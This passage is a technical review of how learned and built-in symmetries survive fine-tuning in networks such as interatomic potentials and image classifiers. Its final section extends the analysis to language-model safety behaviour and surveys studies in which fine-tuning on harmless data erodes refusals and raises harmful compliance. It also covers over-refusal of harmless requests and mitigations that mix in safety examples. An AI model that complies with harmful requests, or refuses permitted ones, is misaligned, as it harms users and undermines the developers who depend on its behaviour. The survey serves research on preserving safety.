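Fine-tuning all the weights worked best by the usual criteria but left the potential unphysical elsewhere. It gave the lowest force error on the new material, and all three versions predicted the energy barrier well. In the three-atom test, the part of the energy that depends on all three atoms together should vanish as one atom moves away, but after full fine-tuning it no longer did. In the simulation, a crystal that should have stayed near 300 kelvin heated to 1,960 kelvin within 100 steps, and soon after, the computed positions were no longer finite numbers.

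The overall score somewhat exaggerates the contrast because it is a geometric mean, which one or two scores near zero can pull down sharply. The failed simulation is independent evidence of a serious problem. Neither force error would have revealed the problem, since on the sulfur crystal the version that failed had a lower error than the two that ran normally.

The potential lost other properties but kept its rotational symmetry. The rotation and mirror-reflection scores stayed at 1.000, as did the scores for describing the same crystal with a different repeating unit and for forces that match the energy. The algebra of built-in symmetry predicts this, and the experiment confirmed it on a practical network whose behaviour had otherwise changed drastically.

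Hänseroth and Dreßler also test whether shifting or rotating a relaxed cluster of atoms leaves its energy unchanged to second order. The score on this test fell from 0.368 to 0.018. A rotation-invariant energy must pass at an exact minimum, but the test finds the minimum numerically and estimates the curvature from small displacements. The score also drops if the supposed minimum is unstable in some directions. Given the perfect rotation score, a distorted energy surface is a more likely cause of the low value than a broken symmetry.

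Karras and colleagues' alias-free image generators, described earlier, likewise kept their approximate equivariance through transfer.

### The missing direct comparison

Biscione and Bowers measured a learned invariance before and after fine-tuning. Hänseroth and Dreßler did the same for a built-in symmetry, but with different data, a different transformation and a different measure. No one appears to have fine-tuned both kinds of network on the same new task and published the equivariance error of each before and after.

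Two recent papers come close to testing whether learned invariance survives transfer. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) compares an ordinary image classifier with a rotation-equivariant version under four levels of rotation augmentation. With the strongest augmentation, the ordinary classifier still had an equivariance error of 0.179, and its accuracy varied between 85.0% and 86.5% over the four quarter-turns. The equivariant classifier's accuracy stayed between 88.4% and 88.6%. But both were trained on a single task, so there was no transfer. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) reports the invariance error of pretrained vision models after fine-tuning, but it fine-tunes them to give them an approximate symmetry, not to test whether they keep one.

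Biscione and Bowers's study also allows a rough comparison with built-in invariance. They added global average pooling to VGG16 networks without pretraining and trained them at one location. The networks were then about 98% invariant across the canvas, so this training did not remove the invariance that came from the architecture. But these networks had no earlier training to forget. ResNet-50 already contains a global average pooling layer and still failed to become invariant without pretraining. Its errors formed a checkerboard pattern that Biscione and Bowers connect to its strides.

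Interatomic potentials would be a good subject for the full experiment, because pretrained versions of both kinds exist and engineers routinely fine-tune them. There is also reason to expect a difference. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many orientations of an atom's surroundings a network must see to learn rotational symmetry. They take the sphere on which the furthest important neighbours lie, with a radius of about 4 ångström, and divide its surface into patches 0.1 ångström wide:

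4π × 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000.

A large pretraining dataset can supply that many, partly because similar surroundings recur in different orientations. A set of 572 configurations of one layered crystal almost certainly would not supply enough unless the engineer added rotated copies. Fine-tuning PET on the molybdenum disulfide set would therefore be a hard test of its learned symmetry, and MACE, which has the symmetry built in, would serve as the comparison. The experiment would have to report the raw differences in energy and force between orientations, because PET's rotation score is already 0.000 before fine-tuning.

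## Keeping, adding or relaxing a symmetry during fine-tuning

An engineer who fine-tunes a network such as PET on a few hundred crystal configurations can help preserve the network's learned symmetry. The simplest way is to keep rotating the training examples at random. Other methods limit how the weights can change, or build the symmetry into the computation around the network. All of these methods require the engineer to know which symmetry the new task has, and a wrong choice can remove information that the task needs.

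### Augmenting and freezing

Continuing augmentation during fine-tuning keeps transformed examples in the training data, without which the weights can drift away from invariance. Each training step takes about as much compute as before, but the resulting network isn't guaranteed to be invariant. In *Equi-Tuning*, Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four pretrained image classifiers on a small set of insect photographs and tested them on images rotated by random multiples of 90 degrees. Adding such rotations to the fine-tuning data raised the accuracy of three networks by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. The accuracy of the fourth, VGG-11, fell by 1.2 points, but its results had a standard deviation of more than 11 points over five runs.

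Freezing layers protects their symmetry but makes the network less flexible. The best measurements of this loss of flexibility come from interatomic potentials with built-in symmetry, which don't need freezing to protect it. *Magnitude-Modulated Equivariant Adapter for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Yuan and Tao, 2026) adapted a MACE potential to aspirin using 50 configurations of the molecule. Training only the output layers, 0.3% of the weights, gave an energy error about 2.5 times that of full fine-tuning.

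Freezing fewer layers can cause a much smaller loss of accuracy. *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways to fine-tune MACE potentials. On salt water, full fine-tuning gave an energy error of 0.45 meV per atom, and two versions with some layers frozen gave 0.46 and 0.74.

### Penalising the distance from E

A penalty lets all the weights change but discourages asymmetric changes. As before, write the weights as W = X + Y, where X lies in the equivariant subspace E and Y is the departure from it. Nordenfors and Flinth add a term to the augmented loss:

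S(W) = R_aug(W) + (γ/2)‖Y‖².

Unlike ordinary weight decay, this term shrinks only the asymmetric part of the weights. The number γ sets its strength.

Nordenfors and Flinth prove that, for any starting distance from E, a large enough γ makes the weights approach E exponentially fast under gradient flow. The theorem requires the earlier conditions on the group and the layers, plus three more: the augmented loss cannot be negative, its curvature in directions leading out of E is at least some number σ (which may be negative), and its third derivative is bounded.

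1. Gradient flow never increases S. Since R_aug is not negative, ‖Y‖² can never exceed α = ‖Y₀‖² + 2R_aug(W₀)/γ, where W₀ and Y₀ are the starting values.
2. Near E, the departure changes at the rate dY/dt ≈ −H_aug Y − γY, with an error of order ‖Y‖². There is no constant term, because the gradient of the augmented loss at a point in E has no outward part.
3. It follows that ½ d‖Y‖²/dt ≤ (C√α − σ − γ)‖Y‖², where the constant C comes from the bound on the third derivative.
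4. If γ is greater than C√α − σ, the bracket is negative and ‖Y‖² shrinks exponentially.

The theorem's conditions matter in the artificial two-weight example from the section on augmentation. The loss there falls without limit as the weights move away from E, so the theorem doesn't cover it. For weights (e, −e), the penalised loss is a constant minus ½cosh(2e), plus γe². With γ = 2, the weights return to E if e starts below about 1.1. Above that, the cosh term outgrows the penalty and the weights keep moving away from E.

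Without augmentation, the penalty must also counteract the outward part of the gradient, which adds a constant term to the second step of the proof. The lower bound on the curvature may also be smaller, because augmentation averages the curvature over the group.

A penalty can still help a network fine-tuned on unbalanced data. In the other two-weight example, plain fine-tuning on the single case (1, 0), whose correct output is 2, moved the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 1). With γ = 1 and the same step size, the weights move to (1.5, 1), then to (1.625, 1.125), and eventually to (2, 2). They leave E at first, but the penalty brings them back because a symmetric solution fits the data perfectly.

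If no symmetric solution fits, the weights stay outside E for any finite γ. Suppose the data also contain the case (0, 1), wrongly labelled 1. Minimising the sum of the two losses and the penalty gives weights of (1.5 + e, 1.5 − e), with

e = 1 / (2(1 + γ)).

The weights are (1.75, 1.25) at γ = 1 and (1.55, 1.45) at γ = 9. Augmentation would set e to zero, because each input would appear equally often with both labels.

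Nordenfors and Flinth's MNIST experiment used four penalty strengths (0.0001, 0.01, 1 and 100), with 30 runs for each. At 100, the networks stayed close to E both with and without augmentation. The unaugmented network already drifted at 1, and the augmented one drifted at 0.0001. This order agrees with the theory, although the theorem does not cover the random augmentation and small batches used in the experiment.

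Applying the penalty to an ordinary pretrained network is harder. The engineer must choose how every hidden layer's features should transform. The network may also have learned nearly symmetric outputs without weights near E, as Santos-Escriche and colleagues' Transformer did. In that case, a strong penalty would pull the weights away from their pretrained values. A penalty on differences between outputs, like the one in the alias-free diffusion models, avoids this problem but requires extra passes through the network during training.

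### Equivariant adapters

Full fine-tuning preserves a network's built-in symmetry as long as the program stores the weights as coefficients of a basis of E, but newly added parts can break it. MACE's features come in several orders. Features of order 0 are plain numbers that rotation does not change, those of order 1 are vectors, and those of order ℓ have 2ℓ + 1 components that rotation mixes with one another. Each order has many channels, for example 128 separate vectors at order 1.

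An ordinary LoRA update treats all these numbers as one list and mixes them freely. Suppose it adds 0.1 times the x-component of a vector to an order-0 feature s. For the vector (1, 0, 0), the update raises s by 0.1. A half-turn about the z-axis changes the vector to (−1, 0, 0), and the update then lowers s by 0.1, so s now depends on orientation. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude in *ELoRA* (2025) that the standard adapter methods inevitably break the equivariance of such potentials.

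The remedy is to give each order its own update. In the version that Tompa and colleagues added to MACE, the weight matrix for order ℓ changes from W_ℓ to

W_ℓ + B_ℓA_ℓ,

where A_ℓ and B_ℓ are thin matrices that mix channels but never components. The update adds whole vectors to whole vectors, so rotating all the inputs rotates the result. For 128 channels and an inner width of 4, it has 1,024 trainable numbers per order, compared with 16,384 in the full matrix. ELoRA also keeps the orders separate, and the engineer can add its finished update to the original weights, so the adapted network runs as fast as before.

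Jin and colleagues' magnitude-modulated adapter is more restrictive. A small trainable network takes the order-0 features and computes one number for each channel. The adapter adds the numbers for the order-0 channels to those features, and multiplies each vector or higher-order feature by a factor computed from its channel's number. This preserves equivariance because rotation does not change the order-0 features or the factors computed from them, and scaling a vector before rotating it gives the same result as scaling it afterward. But the factors depend on the input, so engineers cannot merge the adapter into the original weights, and it slows the network slightly.

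The following results are for aspirin, with full fine-tuning set to 100.

| Method | Trainable weights | Energy error | Force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 751,896 | 100 | 100 |
| ELoRA | 175,880 | 82 | 77 |
| Magnitude-modulated adapter | 151,354 | 75 | 69 |
| Ordinary adapter | – | 113 | 110 |
| Output layers only | 0.3% of all | 245 | 154 |

The ordinary adapter, which breaks the symmetry, did worse than full fine-tuning, and the two equivariant adapters did better. Broken symmetry is a plausible reason the ordinary adapter did worse, although the adapters also differ in other ways. Preserving the symmetry cannot explain why the equivariant adapters beat full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning preserves it too. Jin and colleagues attribute this advantage to less overfitting and forgetting, which is reasonable with only 50 training examples. Wang and colleagues report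 similar gains for ELoRA on ten inorganic datasets, averaging 12.3% for energies and 14.4% for forces.

The ranking reverses when the new task is far from the old one. Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned a potential on aspirin after pretraining on inorganic compounds. Full fine-tuning was the most accurate, while ELoRA's energy error was 10% higher and the magnitude-modulated adapter's was 17% higher. Full fine-tuning also did best when Tompa and colleagues adapted an inorganic potential to organic and biological molecules, and LoRA with a small inner width was sometimes worse than training from scratch. On a narrower task, a reaction between small molecules, LoRA had the lower energy error (0.02 against 0.05 meV per atom) and full fine-tuning had the lower force error (3.8 against 4.1 meV/Å).

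Training settings may explain part of the disagreement about full fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues used the same settings for every method. Tompa and colleagues tuned them separately for each method and found that LoRA tolerated a learning rate ten times higher, so using a shared rate can favour one method. They also recommend switching off weight decay, because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than their pretrained values.

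Preserving equivariance did not prevent forgetting in Tompa and colleagues' tests, as in Hänseroth and Dreßler's experiment. Full fine-tuning on the organic molecules increased the potential's errors on the kind of data it was originally trained on by orders of magnitude. LoRA reduced the damage somewhat. Only replay kept the errors close to their original level, and it needed about 3 to 15 times as much computation.

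The same approach works for networks that generate three-dimensional structures. *GeoAda* (2025) adds adapters to diffusion models by training copies of selected layers and feeding their output back through an equivariant layer whose weights start at zero. The adapted model therefore starts with the same outputs as the original, and the paper proves that it remains equivariant to rotations and shifts.

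### Averaging over the group

Averaging can give an ordinary pretrained network an exact symmetry that it never had. For a finite group with |G| elements, the new network computes

f_G(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g ρ₂(g)⁻¹ f(ρ₁(g)x).

This is the average that Shen and colleagues used to split the loss, but here it becomes the network's output. For an invariant output, ρ₂ drops out, and the proof takes two lines:

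f_G(ρ₁(h)x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(ρ₁(gh)x)
= (1/|G|) Σ_g f(ρ₁(g)x) = f_G(x).

The second line holds because gh runs through the whole group as g does. The proof uses no property of f, so the average is invariant for any weights. Fine-tuning therefore cannot break the symmetry as long as the averaging is kept.

Basu and colleagues call fine-tuning the averaged network equi-tuning. They show that the average is the equivariant function whose outputs are closest to the original network's, measured by squared distance over all transformed inputs. The averaged network needs one forward pass per group element, which means four for quarter-turns, or eight if the group also includes reflections. The computation needed for fine-tuning grows by the same factor.

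On the insect photographs, averaging over four rotations did better than ordinary fine-tuning, with or without augmentation, for all four networks.

| Network | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with augmentation | Equi-tuned, quarter-turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 88.9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 89.4% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| VGG-11 | 78.3% | 77.1% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet | 86.8% | 88.9% | 91.5% |

Adding augmentation to equi-tuning changed its accuracy by less than 0.3 points, which makes sense because the averaged network already gives the same output for every rotated copy of an input.

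Averaging without further training can make a network worse. The damaged weights (2, 1) from the two-weight example give the correct output of 2 for the input (1, 0). Averaging over the swap gives 1.5 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the network becomes symmetric but is wrong on (1, 0), which it had learned. Fine-tuning the averaged network on (1, 0) alone corrects this. Both weights have the same gradient, so they move to (2.5, 1.5) and both outputs become 2. The weights still differ by 1, but the averaged network is exactly invariant.

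*To Augment or Not to Augment?* proves a related result for linear regression with more examples than weights. If the data are not symmetric, averaging the predictor only after training can increase the error without limit, whereas training on all transformed copies always reduces the expected error. For 100 examples, 50 features (10 of them invariant) and noise of variance 1, the paper's formulas show the expected excess error falling from 1.02 to 0.11.

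A stronger example comes from SCAN, a language dataset of simple commands that a network must translate into actions. In one version, the word "jump" appears in training only by itself, and the test includes commands such as "jump twice". The relevant group swaps "jump" with "run" in both the commands and the actions. An ordinary recurrent network scored 0% on the test. Basu, Katdare and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* that averaging without fine-tuning raised this to only 7.1% and lowered accuracy on familiar kinds of command from 99.1% to 62.5%. In the earlier study, fine-tuning the averaged network for 10,000 steps had brought test accuracy to 97.9%, close to the 98.3% of a network with the symmetry built in.

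### Weighted averages and standard poses

The plain average gives a pretrained network's poor outputs for unfamiliar orientations as much weight as its good ones. Basu and colleagues therefore propose λ-equitune, a weighted average:

f_λ(x) = Σ_g λ(ρ₁(g)x) ρ₂(g)⁻¹ f(ρ₁(g)x) / Σ_g λ(ρ₁(g)x).

A small network λ learns to give a positive weight to each transformed copy of the input. If the correct class scores 0.9 for the upright copy and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 for the others, the plain average is 0.4. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.7. It is still invariant because each weight depends only on its own transformed copy, so rotating the input only reorders the terms.

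The extreme option, which Basu and colleagues call equizero, gives one copy all the weight. The network processes and scores every copy, then uses only the best. On SCAN, choosing the copy with the most confident output raised test accuracy to 75.2% without fine-tuning. But Basu and colleagues found no score that worked well for ordinary image classifiers, where equizero did worse than the plain average and λ-equitune did better than both. Choosing a single copy also makes gradients harder to compute, and in longer fine-tuning on SCAN the plain average did slightly better than equizero.

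Canonicalisation rotates each input to a standard pose before the main network processes it. Basu and colleagues describe a version by Kaba and colleagues in which a small equivariant network h predicts the input's pose. Since h is equivariant, h(gx) = g·h(x), and so

h(gx)⁻¹gx = h(x)⁻¹g⁻¹gx = h(x)⁻¹x.

The main network therefore receives the same input however the original was rotated, so the symmetry holds whatever the network's weights are. Kaba and colleagues used this to train networks from scratch, but the algebra is the same for a pretrained one.

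| Method | Passes through the main network for quarter-turns | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4 | none |
| Weighted average | 4 | a small network for the weights |
| Best-scoring copy | 4 | a suitable score |
| Predicted standard pose | 1 | a small equivariant network |

In Basu and colleagues' timings with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the weighted average took 46% to 66% longer than the plain one. Canonicalisation takes less computation and can handle continuous groups, which have too many elements to average over. But rotating a pixel image by an arbitrary angle still causes interpolation errors. Also, if two poses of an object fit almost equally well, a small change to the image can switch which one is chosen and change the output abruptly.

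### When the new task needs the discarded information

All these guarantees hurt performance if the new task lacks the symmetry, as with the 6s and 9s mentioned earlier. If the features are invariant to half-turns, no new output layer can distinguish the two digits.

Learned invariance can cause the same problem even if nobody intended to teach it. Speicher and colleagues pasted small pictures of ten objects onto CIFAR-10 photographs, choosing the object and its position at random. They pretrained one network to classify these photographs and another to classify the same photographs without the objects. They then froze the features and trained a new output layer to recognise the pasted objects.

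The network that had never encountered the objects recognised 56% of them, while the one that had learned to ignore them recognised only 15%, where guessing would give 10%. Changing the object also altered the second network's features much less (a sensitivity of 0.08, against 0.21 for the first). In further tests, networks became much less sensitive to the objects even when only some of the pretraining images contained them. Freezing the features preserves harmful invariances as well as useful ones, whereas full fine-tuning could probably restore some of the lost information because it can change the early layers.

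### Data with preferred orientations

Orientation can carry useful information even if rotating an object never changes its correct label. Mugs usually stand upright in photographs, so a network can use the handle's position as a clue. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* proposes a test for preferred orientations. The engineer leaves half the data alone, rotates the other half at random and trains a classifier to tell the halves apart. If all orientations are equally likely in the original data, the classifier cannot do better than 50%. If every original image is upright and the random rotations are 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, the best possible accuracy is 87.5%, because a quarter of the rotated images stay upright and can't be told apart from the originals.

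The MNIST digits scored 86.9%, close to this maximum. For three-dimensional rotations, ModelNet40 (computer models of objects in 40 categories) scored 93.9% and QM9 (a set of small molecules) scored 98.3%. All three datasets therefore have strongly preferred orientations, but symmetry didn't have the same effect on all of them.

| ModelNet40 network | Accuracy, original orientations | Accuracy, random orientations |
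|---|---|---|
| Trained without augmentation | 78.1% | 16.9% |
| Trained with augmentation | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Built-in symmetry | 60.1% | 60.1% |

On ModelNet40, both kinds of symmetry lowered scores by at least 16 points when the test objects were in their usual orientations. On molecules, they mostly helped or did little harm, even when the test data wasn't rotated. In predicting dipoles for QM7b, a related set of molecules, augmentation roughly halved the error and built-in symmetry reduced it by 59%.

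A second test, which measures how well a network can predict the label from an object's orientation alone, partly explains the difference. Orientation gave some information about the category on ModelNet40, where accuracy was 12.5%, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, but almost none on QM9. The paper also suggests that symmetry helps with molecules because small groups of atoms occur in many orientations even when whole molecules are aligned. In a test on such groups from QM9, the classifier's score fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. If this explanation is right, rotating whole molecules to a standard pose would not give the full benefit of equivariant layers.

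The right choice for fine-tuning therefore depends on the inputs the network will receive in use. The unaugmented ModelNet40 network is the best of the three if objects are always upright and by far the worst if they are not.

### Relaxing the symmetry

When the new task needs only some orientation information, the engineer can often keep equivariant features and relax the symmetry at the output. In the four-pixel example of group convolution, a quarter-turn changed the first score from 17 to 6. An unrestricted output layer can use this difference to tell the two images apart, and it could separate 6s from 9s in the same way. This doesn't work if the pretrained network takes the maximum of the scores before the new layer.

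An engineer can limit the range of transformations used in augmentation. Rotating digits by at most 30 degrees teaches the network to tolerate a slight tilt without making a 6 look like a 9. Repeating these rotations eventually turns the digit upside down, so they do not form a group and the theorems about augmented training no longer apply. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* also cites a method by Benton and colleagues (2020) for learning the distribution of transformations from the data.

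A weak penalty is another form of relaxation. In the two-weight example with conflicting labels, suppose both labels are correct and the task is asymmetric. The best weights are then (2, 1), and the penalty moves them to (1.75, 1.25) at γ = 1. Reducing γ fits the new task better but keeps less of the symmetry. The network is no longer exactly equivariant, so the engineer has to measure how much asymmetry remains.

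A symmetry can also apply to only part of the output. Basu and colleagues averaged the language model GPT-2 over swaps of paired words, such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she". The averaged model gives "dad" after "he is a" the same probability as "mom" after "she is a". This requires sorting the whole vocabulary into paired words, which the swap exchanges, and neutral words, which it leaves alone. Their relaxed version exempts a third set of words from the symmetry. The guarantee then holds for the probability of each remaining word but not for whole sentences, which may contain exempt words. Without fine-tuning, both versions reduced the differences in how favourably the model described demographic groups, in tests with 500 generated texts per group.

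## What the comparison suggests about learned safety behaviour

A programmer can list the word pairs that GPT-2 should treat alike, such as "he" and "she", and make the symmetry exact by averaging over the swaps. Developers also want a language model to decline a harmful request however the user words it, but nobody can list all the possible wordings. The model has to learn this behaviour from examples, much as an ordinary image classifier learns rotation invariance from rotated copies of images. If the comparison holds, later fine-tuning could weaken the behaviour in the same way.

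### The analogy and its predictions

Let x be a harmful request, t a rewording that keeps its meaning, and f(x) the model's choice between refusing and complying. Developers want two things:

f(x) = refuse
f(t(x)) = f(x) for every such t.

The second condition is an invariance, and the rest of the analogy follows from it.

| Symmetry in images or molecules | Safety behaviour in a language model |
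|---|---|
| Rotated copy of an input | Reworded harmful request |
| Same label for every copy | Refusal for every wording |
| Training on rotated copies | Safety training on varied harmful requests |
| Fine-tuning on upright images only | Fine-tuning on other tasks, with no refusals in the data |
| Layers confined to the equivariant subspace E | No known counterpart |

The fourth row is only a loose match. When Biscione and Bowers fine-tuned networks on objects at one position, the data still included one version of each object. But a set of coding problems contains no harmful requests in any wording, so training on it can affect refusal only through the weights that both tasks share.

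Fine-tuning without augmentation removes the part of the loss that kept the weights near E. By analogy, refusal could erode even if the new data are harmless, and mixing in safety examples should reduce this erosion. A task less similar to the safety training should do more damage, as harder datasets did in the image experiments. Good safety scores before fine-tuning should be poor predictors of scores afterwards, because they don't show whether fine-tuning will include anything that maintains the behaviour.

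Most published studies measure harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. They usually put each request in a single plain wording, which tests the first condition above but not the second. High compliance also doesn't imply that invariance was lost, because a model that complies with everything is perfectly invariant to wording. These studies therefore show whether a learned behaviour survives, a broader question than whether an invariance does.

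### Erosion on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens the safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After the models were fine-tuned for one pass through Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of responses with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another general-purpose dataset, raised the share by 19.4 and 11.5 percentage points, respectively.

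More recent measurements show larger effects, but these depend a lot on the kind of fine-tuning. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca. They started from each model as released and from two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. The table gives harmful compliance in percent.

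| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
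| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

The effects of full fine-tuning look large, but this training also damaged the models in other ways. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the released Llama model's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000 (guessing would give about 25%). With LoRA, it scored 68.2% after 100 examples and 65.3% after 5,000. After LoRA training on 100 examples, the two released models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than before. Their safety behaviour eroded only with more data, and it eroded far more in Llama than in Qwen.

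Several rounds of LoRA fine-tuning also eroded safety behaviour. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained models on code completion, summaries of German news and science questions, one after another, in all six orders. Harmful compliance rose in every order, on average from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B, from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 2.1% to 8.5% for Gemma-2-9B.

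The same fine-tuning cut Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests that look dangerous from 72.4% to about 12%. This looks like a general shift towards compliance. If the model had lost only its invariance to wording, it would still refuse plainly worded harmful requests but comply with disguised ones.

All these models are far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models are equally fragile.

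### Why avoiding safety-critical weights may not help

Refusal seems to depend strongly on only a few directions in the space of a model's billions of weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can gradually move the weights along those directions, even if its first steps avoid them.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Let w be a weight that the new task needs and s a weight that must stay at 0 for refusal to work. Both start at 0, and the fine-tuning loss is

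½(w − 1)² − c·w·s,

where c couples the two. The gradient for s is −cw, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only w. As training continues, w grows roughly in proportion to time t, so s starts to grow at the rate ct and reaches about ct²/2. If the safety loss is ½λs², it is then about

λc²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16. If the first step had moved s, s would have grown in proportion to t, and doubling the time would have multiplied the loss by only 4.

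Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law as a lower bound on the damage early in training. They assume that the original model is optimal for the safety behaviour and that the new task's loss has this kind of coupling. The theorem shows that checking the first gradient isn't enough to rule out damage to safety, but not that every fine-tuning task causes such damage, since c could be zero.

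### Mixing safety examples into fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also added safety examples, which pair harmful instructions with refusals, to Alpaca. With 250, 500 and 1,000 of these examples, the worst-score rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, respectively. All three rates are lower than the 31.8% without safety examples but well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had more success, and they separated two ways of using the examples. They mixed the same 500 examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. Of these, 350 paired harmful requests with refusals, and 150 paired harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. The loss was

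L = L_task + β·L_answer + α·L_match.

L_answer trains the model to give the supplied answers, which resembles continued augmentation. L_match penalises differences between the model's word scores and the original model's on these examples, so it preserves the original behaviour, whether good or bad. The results below are percentages averaged over three task orders.

| | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: harmless requests refused |
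|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Task data only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Matching the original | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Both terms prevented the erosion, and performance on the three tasks hardly changed. But the supplied answers made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless requests. Matching the original avoided most of those refusals but left most of Mistral's original compliance with harmful requests in place. In two of the task orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. This lowered refusals of harmless requests by 11 to 15 points and raised compliance with harmful ones by 1 to 6.

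They also tracked the direction in the models' features that best separates harmful from harmless requests. In Mistral, this direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.74 after training on task data alone and 0.72 after training with supplied answers, but harmful compliance was 69.6% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. An internal measure can therefore be a poor guide to a model's outputs, as with an image network's distance from E.

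Developers rarely release the data they used for safety training, so someone who wants to keep safety examples in the fine-tuning data may have none. *GR-SAP* (2026) has the model generate substitute examples from its own answers before fine-tuning begins. Like the matching term above, this can preserve only behaviour that the model already has.

General safety examples may also fail to protect a specific behaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four models on data that were acceptable in a research setting, and all four then behaved worse in a setting where privacy mattered. Adding general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the fine-tuning data four to one. Similarly, Speicher and colleagues found that pretraining on the wrong transformations is a poor substitute for pretraining on the right ones.

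### Whether distant tasks do more damage

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found some evidence against the prediction about distance. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves so they could vary the safety data. For each later task, they picked the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples whose features were most similar to the task's data, the same number of the least similar, or a random set. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. Lower harmfulness scores are better.

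| Safety training data | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

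In all four comparisons, models with the least similar safety data kept their safety behaviour better than those with the most similar, by 3 to 7 points. The largest gap Hsiung and colleagues report, 10.33 points, came from Alpaca with a few safety examples mixed in. The effect seems real but modest, since the amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity and one random set did worse than either extreme.

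Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results suggest that no single ranking of tasks by distance would predict how much fine-tuning erodes safety behaviour. After one round of fine-tuning, code completion caused the most erosion in Llama (30.4% harmful compliance) and the least in Mistral (59.2%). A task's effect also depended on which tasks came before it. Llama's harmful compliance after fine-tuning on science questions was 10.4% when they were the first task and averaged 47.7% when they were the last.

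This failed prediction weakens the analogy less than it seems to. In the two-weight image example, the drift depended on how strongly the new data pushed the weights away from E, and a distant task need not push them in that direction. Biscione and Bowers's harder datasets probably required larger changes to the weights, but that doesn't mean they were more distant.

### Scores before and after fine-tuning

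Models that score the same before fine-tuning can score very differently afterwards. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, both Llama versions with extra safety training started at 0% harmful compliance, but after full fine-tuning on 100 examples, one reached 85.7% and the other 59.6%. The version with 256 safety examples ended up worse than the released model, although the released model had started at 6.2%.

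Hsiung and colleagues' table shows the opposite tendency, with more safety data giving better scores before fine-tuning and, on the whole, after it. A safety score measured before fine-tuning is therefore somewhat informative about later behaviour, at least when the models differ only in the amount of safety data used to train them. It isn't a reliable substitute for testing the fine-tuned model.

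Some researchers think stronger safety training can make safety behaviour fade faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models trained on more examples of good behaviour performed better at first but deteriorated faster under further training. That further training used data chosen to oppose the behaviour, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning on harmless data.

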